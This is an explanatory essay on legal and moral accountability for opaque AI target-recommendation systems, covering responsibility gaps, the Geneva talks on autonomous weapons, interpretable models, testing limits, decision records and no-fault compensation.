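Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Proving that a commander should have known is easier than proving intent, and it doesn't require explaining a network. But the rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, which the colonel probably didn't do and a program can't. So the general could have ignored a dozen complaints about the software and still not be liable under this rule.

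A state can be responsible without anyone having a guilty mind. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the usual test in 2001: the conduct must be attributable to the state and must breach one of its international obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so the colonel's approval counts as the state's act, and the government can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

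Opacity matters more when the injured side has to prove a breach. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the rule of distinction if its officer makes an honest and reasonable mistake. It is also hard to show that trusting the program was unreasonable when nobody knows what went wrong. A claim about precautions is easier to make, because the two-minute look and the lack of a second source are evidence that the army didn't do everything feasible, whatever the network calculated.

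Victims may still have nowhere to bring a claim. International courts generally need both states' consent to hear a case between them, and states often have immunity in each other's courts. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

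Relatives of the passengers also sued the companies that helped build the ship's combat system. A US appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), ruling that American law bars such suits over wartime combat. Even a court willing to hear the warehouse case would normally ask what was defective, unless the law imposed liability without fault. The program had performed as well as the tests predicted, and the relatives in that case couldn't point to a particular flaw. Criminal liability is even less likely. The ICC can convict someone of assisting a crime only if they acted in order to facilitate it, so selling the army a program that is usually right would not be enough.

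### The responsibility gap

All these routes could fail because the law is badly written or courts lack jurisdiction. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that nobody may deserve the blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and control it.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that it developed from experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
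3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

Robert Sparrow applies a related argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Waging war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
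2. The candidates for a death caused by an autonomous weapon are its designers, the commander who deployed it and the machine.
3. Designers can't foresee every choice of a system built to choose for itself, and they may have warned the army of its limits. The commander didn't choose the target. A machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.
4. Therefore, using such weapons is unjust.

The warehouse strike fits both arguments imperfectly. The colonel controlled the launch, so a gap in responsibility can arise only from what the colonel couldn't know. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, but the army's network had stopped changing by the time its developers tested it. The developers could predict that about five in every hundred recommendations would be wrong, though not this particular mistake. Sparrow's third premise is stronger if the colonel had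 to approve 80 targets an hour, because then the program effectively chose the target.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people chose to deploy the system. The general knew the error rate and accepted it on behalf of the people who would live or work near the targets. The general therefore owes an explanation, but does not necessarily deserve blame. If human analysts had been wrong about 10% of such buildings, the program would have cut mistaken strikes from 20 to 10 in every 200. The general could then justify the decision, and nobody would be at fault for the deaths of the 12 workers. Without such a comparison, the general would have much more to answer for.

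Blame can also be shared. The developers, the general and the colonel may each have contributed too little to deserve full blame but enough to deserve some. A faithful explanation would help to divide it:

| If the network had responded to | Investigators would ask about |
|---|---|
| Lorries arriving from an ammunition factory | Probably nobody's conduct, because this was reasonable evidence |
| A roof type shared by most ammunition stores in the training data | The developers' choice of data |
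| Haze that was absent from the test images | The general's decision to allow use in haze |

Without an explanation for the error, investigators can still find out whether the developers tested the program on food depots, whether the general set limits on its use, and whether the colonel asked for a second source. They may find several failures but be unable to show that any of them caused the deaths. That makes it much harder to award compensation or punish someone for a particular death, but it is less of an obstacle to disciplining someone who skipped a required check.

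Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that designers can prevent responsibility gaps by meeting two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If the image had shown workers carrying flour sacks, the program should have been less likely to recommend the warehouse. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and recognize that they are morally responsible for its effects. If the army never told the colonel about the 5% error rate, the colonel wouldn't be such a person, although the general might be.

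Armies can aim to meet this standard before a strike without anyone reading the network's parameters. But tracking is difficult to confirm. Testers can add flour sacks to a hundred images and watch the output, yet a network that passes may still rely on a shortcut they didn't think to test. A strike can therefore go wrong for an unknown reason even though everyone reasonably believed the system met both conditions.

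The reply that plays down the problem most is that ordinary war already includes deadly errors for which nobody deserves blame. If a careful human analyst had mistaken the flour for ammunition, most people would call it a tragic accident rather than a responsibility gap, and the state might pay compensation. Sparrow's first premise looks too strong if it also makes every war with honest mistakes unjust. Sparrow could answer that a human army at least contains people who can be responsible for their choices, and that replacing them with machines removes this possibility.

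Ten analysts will tend to make different mistakes, whereas one network may misread every flour depot in the country. After the first such strike, the army knows that something is wrong, but without an explanation it doesn't know which of its other targets have the same problem. It can suspend the program, recheck all the targets by other means, or carry on. If it carries on, it can no longer call the next mistake unforeseeable, so the network's opacity is a weaker excuse for the second strike than for the first.

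### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be blamed, even if that person had little control. Under the gap argument, by contrast, nobody would be blamed. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where public accounts stressed the operators' errors although a misleading indicator light had suggested that an open valve was closed.

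The colonel is an obvious candidate, because their name is on the approval and the army can truthfully say that a human made the decision. But the army also chose the software, supplied only one image and set the pace of work. A criminal court might acquit the colonel for lack of intent while a disciplinary board ends their career, so one strike can produce both the gap and the crumple zone. The ICRC's insistence on human responsibility could make this worse if armies adopted only that part of its position and didn't give officers the time, information and authority to reject a recommendation. Officers can't fairly be held responsible for their judgements without all three.

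### What the Geneva texts require people to understand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Russia, the United States and some other countries consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Other governments want new rules to close possible accountability gaps, because the laws of war place duties on states and people, not on machines.

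The draft's provisions on understanding changed several times within a year:

| Stage | What it said about understanding |
|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | States should use testing and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects, and should provide understandable interfaces |
| July 2026 draft | Weapons must meet requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
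| Revision of 3 September 2026 | It must be possible to understand the weapon, and new wording clarifies the disputed terms |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | It must be possible to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances |

The first row comes from the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS). The draft did not mention explainability. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants noticed in January that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for such language, including explainability, to be restored. The ICRC tied the July draft's requirements to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, since an army can't limit effects it can't anticipate.

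Some governments objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in the laws of war. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair explains that understanding is "difficult to ensure", so the revised text would ensure only that understanding is possible. A state might satisfy this weaker wording by giving an officer like the colonel a clear manual, even if the officer approves a strike without having read it.

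The last row is based on the chair's presentation of the adopted report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair did not mention explainability, so it is uncertain whether that requirement survived the last day. Austria complained in the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

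Even the version that named explainability might not have required a reason for each target. People can understand a weapon's anticipated effects from test results, such as a 5% error rate in clear weather, without knowing why it selected a flour warehouse. The December draft also stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents. These clauses rule out blaming the machine, but a court would still need proof of intent or knowledge to convict a particular person.

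The text might not cover the warehouse strike, because a program that only sends recommendations to a colonel is not an autonomous weapon. If the army connected the program to a missile launcher and the combined system could fire by itself, that system would probably count as an autonomous weapon even if a colonel approved every launch, because the definition depends on what a system can do.

The report is also not binding. Turkey stated for the record, in a United Nations transcript, that the report creates no new legal obligations and that its references to human judgement and control set no new standard. It added that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, which are among the first things outside investigators of the warehouse strike would request.

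At the review conference in November, most governments wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by 3:30. The experts are now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

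The group has until the end of 2028 to finish its work, and governments will decide only then whether the result should be binding, according to Jurist. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the group works by consensus, any one government can block a duty to explain, even though campaigners count 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument.

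The ICRC also wants to restore a rule from earlier drafts that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The rule doesn't require anyone to explain the network. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, so a weapon that correctly identified it as a target in the morning could be wrong a few hours later. Under the rule, an autonomous weapon also could not attack a warehouse, even while an army was using it.

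## What could take the place of an explanation?

Even if nobody can provide a faithful explanation, other safeguards could help people check a decision, contest it, assign blame or prevent a repeat. They include models simple enough to read, better testing, detailed records and compensation without proof of fault.

### Readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. If an explanation matched a network's calculation exactly, nobody would need the network. If it agrees with the network only 90% of the time, a defendant can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

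Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret risk score from the *Loomis* case, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
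- The defendant has more than three earlier offences.

When a model consists of a few simple rules, a defendant can check every input and see which rule applied. Shorter forms are also less likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three. A judge can also see which factors the rules leave out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

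Readable models can be more flexible than a short list of rules. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

S = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

A loan officer can read the contribution of an applicant's debt off the debt curve, usually measured against an average applicant. Explainable boosting machines, a popular modern version, also include terms for some pairs of features, which people can read as two-way tables. The earlier two-unit credit network has this form. One of its terms depends only on income and debt, and the other only on debt and years employed, so two tables could replace the network without changing any score. Nobody could do this for a network that combines twenty features at once.

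Reading a model can reveal mistakes that accuracy tests miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The models had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. Using these predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. In an additive model, the researchers could see the asthma term and change it.

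### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated newer additive models, and another research group considers its results strong evidence against the trade-off.

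A large medical comparison supports Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who hasn't. Without two survey answers that could reveal an existing diagnosis, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.843 and the best model 0.844. Removing those answers lowered every model's score by about 0.05, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model.

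At the chosen cut-off, the readable model detected 89% of the men's heart attacks but only 75% of the women's. Editing its curves and adjusting the scores for each sex reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and developers can use those with any model. The readable model had the advantage of showing how sex affected the score through its interactions with age, general health and smoking.

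Broader comparisons are less favourable. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report ratings for 99 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables of data. The ratings use the Elo system, familiar from chess:

| Method | All tables | Choosing a category | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| CatBoost, a large set of decision trees | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
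| Highest-rated method | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 146 points means winning about 70% of head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of 703 means winning about 98%. The highest-rated methods, networks pretrained on many other tables, did not exist when Rudin wrote. But Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, so a method that always won by 0.001 would also get a very high rating.

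The measured difference in performance between readable and unreadable models varies across studies. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an unreadable model scored 0.917 and would rank 8.3% of pairs wrongly, while an additive model scored 0.900 and would rank 10% wrongly. In *XNNTab* (2025), which compared models on seven tables, the best readable model's F1 score was between 0 and 0.06 lower than the best unreadable model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the output depends mainly on many features acting together.

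A lender can't easily predict how well a readable model will perform without trying several. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For tasks with two categories, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which would work best.

Rudin proposes banning unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would make organisations that introduce an unreadable model report the accuracy of readable alternatives. This rule fits the mixed evidence better. A lender would struggle to justify an unreadable model for an improvement of 0.001, but an improvement of 0.06 could spare many applicants a mistaken refusal.

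Of the substitutes, readable models do the most to help people check and contest a decision. But they can't show whether an input is true or why the lender chose this model. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that equally accurate additive models can show quite different patterns, the same problem that the Rashomon set creates for networks.

### Images and radar

A single pixel means little to a person, so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues argue that researchers have still made image networks much more interpretable without losing accuracy.

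One option is a concept bottleneck, a network that first scores concepts people have chosen, such as "bone spurs" or "narrowed joint" in a knee X-ray. A second, usually simpler step grades the X-ray from those scores alone. A doctor who sees a wrong concept score can correct it and rerun the second step. When Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design in 2020, it graded knee X-rays about as accurately as an ordinary network. On photographs of birds, the best version had an error rate of about 20%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. People still can't read how the network gets from pixels to concepts, and somebody has to label the concepts in the training images.

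None of these studies used radar images, so they don't show the trade-offs of making a radar classifier readable. Analysts may also find it hard to label concepts such as "turret" in a radar image, where such parts can be barely visible. A simpler option is to restrict the network's input. In Shaya's experiments, networks given only a square around the vehicle were slightly less accurate in familiar scenes but more accurate in new ones. Cropping the image guarantees that nothing outside the square influenced the output, although it doesn't make the network readable.

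### Knowing when a system fails

Wood argues that soldiers mainly need to know when a system will fail, whether or not they know why. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. If a soldier can intervene, a short explanation may omit the crucial factor, and a full one may take too long to read. Wood also worries that explainability could become a "check box", with commanders assuming that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, and giving it to people with little experience of it.

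Wood compares opaque systems to combat dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind but learns when it is likely to misbehave, and may predict this better than an animal psychologist who knows more about why dogs act as they do. Based on this comparison, Wood (2026) proposes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that the people who will handle a system should take part in its training and try to make it fail. They should then decide when it is safe to use, bear responsibility for the results and help engineers investigate mistakes.

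This would help with checking and give investigators a named person to question. But naming a handler closes the responsibility gap fairly only if that person could foresee the failure and had the authority to stop the strike. Otherwise, the handler becomes another moral crumple zone. Wood also points out that a fault in one AI system can spread across many networked weapons, unlike a dog's mistake. A dog's handler sees at once what the dog has done, whereas an analyst may never learn whether a target was correct. Maven also has far too many users for all of them to take part in its training.

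The philosopher Alex London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also sometimes harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. London concludes that where doctors understand the causes poorly, they should care more about tested accuracy than about explanations, since choosing a less accurate model can lead to deaths.

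London replies that the pneumonia models' prediction about asthma was correct for patients who received normal hospital care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care, which is a different question. Regulators should therefore approve a system only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

The comparison is weaker for networks used in a new setting. The COVID-19 network passed its original test but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Medical researchers can at least run a trial at the new hospital and follow the patients, but armies often can't do the same with targets.

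### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a form of advance testing. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. To review a network, reviewers need evidence of how often it misidentifies targets and under what conditions, but Article 36 does not require an explanation of each output.

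States don't have to publish the reviews, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty to conduct them covers software that only recommends targets. Developers can also retrain a network after the review, in which case the old test results may no longer apply.

Even a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, the limit is about 3/n:

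| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Mistakes in 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

These limits hold only if the trials resemble actual use. Suppose the network fails 1% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in haze, but testers run all 300 trials in clear weather. If a fifth of actual use is in haze, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. The army could test each combination of vehicle type and weather separately, but ten vehicle types and five kinds of weather would require 50 × 300 = 15,000 trials.

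This problem is especially serious in war because the enemy can deliberately change the conditions, for example by disguising vehicles once it learns what the network recognises. Wood concedes that training can't cover every scenario. Testers also need to know the right answer for each test. They can park a tank in a field and check whether the network finds it, but they can't assemble 300 people who are known for certain to belong to an armed group.

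An explanation, such as a heatmap that highlights the background, could help engineers predict that the network will fail in a new landscape before anyone has tested it there. Testing alone can show which conditions to avoid, but an officer can't use it to determine whether the network has misidentified the target on the screen.

### Loosening oversight in stages

Because a small test can't rule out rare failures, an organisation can keep testing while it uses a system. Utah began such a pilot in October 2026, allowing an AI from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three levels of oversight:

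- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the physicians found no mistakes among the first 100 patients, they could rule out an error rate above about 3%. After 500, the limit would be 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for this pilot, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

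An army could copy these stages by having a second team assess each of the first 500 proposed targets without seeing the software's recommendation. It would be harder to know when to relax the checks, because both teams could rely on the same false database entry, and their agreement would then look like evidence that the software was right.

### Records of each decision

Records are useful even when nobody can explain the network. After the strike on the flour warehouse, investigators would want at least the following:

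| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Each data source, and when someone last verified it | Was the information out of date? |
| The model version, its settings and the exact input | Would a different input have changed the output? |
| Everything on the officer's screen | Did the officer have any warning? |
| The time spent and the documents opened | Could the officer have checked the evidence? |
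| The name and authority of whoever approved the strike | Who has to justify it? |

Storing the model and its input lets investigators run the experiments the colonel had no time for. They could remove the lorries from the image and see whether the program still recommended the warehouse. If it responded to the type of roof, they could search the records for other targets with that roof and recheck those first.

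Most records help only after the decision. But an officer who can see what each reviewer confirmed, and when, may spot an unchecked entry, like the one in Minab, before a strike.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and will generally require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems such as credit-scoring software. Six months may be too short for a serious investigation. The Minab inquiry, which falls outside the Act, has already lasted longer.

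Records of time spent can't prove that an officer read a file. Approving a target after eight seconds rules out having read ten pages, but an officer who has the file open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. Outsiders also need access to the records to use them to contest a decision, and the army that carried out the strike controls them. The army could send a digital fingerprint of each record to an independent body. This would reveal any later alteration without disclosing secrets, though a court or inspector would still need the power to demand the record itself.

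### Liability without fault

Victims can receive compensation even if nobody discovers what went wrong. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states pay for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, even when nobody intended the violation. Crootof calls such wrongs "war torts", after the branch of law that compensates people for injuries. A 2022 version of the proposal would also make states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks. The families of the 12 warehouse workers would then have to prove who carried out the strike and what harm it did, but not that the colonel was reckless or the network defective.

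A similar rule exists for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed compensation under the treaty, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

Liability also gives states a financial reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose an army carries out 200 strikes, 5% of them mistaken, and owes $2 million for each mistake. Halving the error rate would prevent five mistakes and save $10 million, so the army would gain if it could do this by spending less than that on better data or testing.

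The incentive disappears if nobody can enforce the payments. A state could deny that it carried out the strike or claim that the dead were fighters, and victims would still need a court or claims commission with power over it. Few governments are likely to accept such a rule for their own armed forces. A rich state might also treat payments as an ordinary cost of war. Compensation without fault doesn't identify who made a mistake, so it can't replace a criminal or disciplinary investigation.

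Civilian law has moved further. Under a 2024 EU directive, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for injuries caused by a defect even if the maker was not careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect exists once the victim shows that it is likely. The directive could help a patient injured by a diagnostic network, but not a borrower whose only loss was a loan.

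### Comparison with human reasons

Defenders of opaque systems object that people also give false reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. The reasons in the language models' hotel recommendations likewise hardly ever included a hotel's place in the list.

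The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people can be a double standard. Nobody asks judges to describe their brain activity. An explanation that gives reasons, such as which factors counted and why, should be enough for an algorithm too.

One reply is that people who give a reason do more than report a cause. If a loan officer says "your debt is too high", a manager can ask why another applicant with the same debt got a loan. The officer may then reconsider, or have to follow the stated rule in future. A sentence from a separate explanation program has no such effect on the network's later decisions.

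It can also be reasonable to demand more from machines than from people, because investigators can rerun a network but not a person's decision, and one hidden fault can affect millions of cases.

The research on human reasons casts doubt on anyone's account of their own decision. Courts don't rely entirely on such accounts. An appeal court usually asks whether a judge's written reasons and the evidence justify the ruling, not whether those reasons caused it. If commanders were held to a similar standard, reviewers would judge the evidence for a strike rather than anyone's account of how the officer or the network reached the decision.
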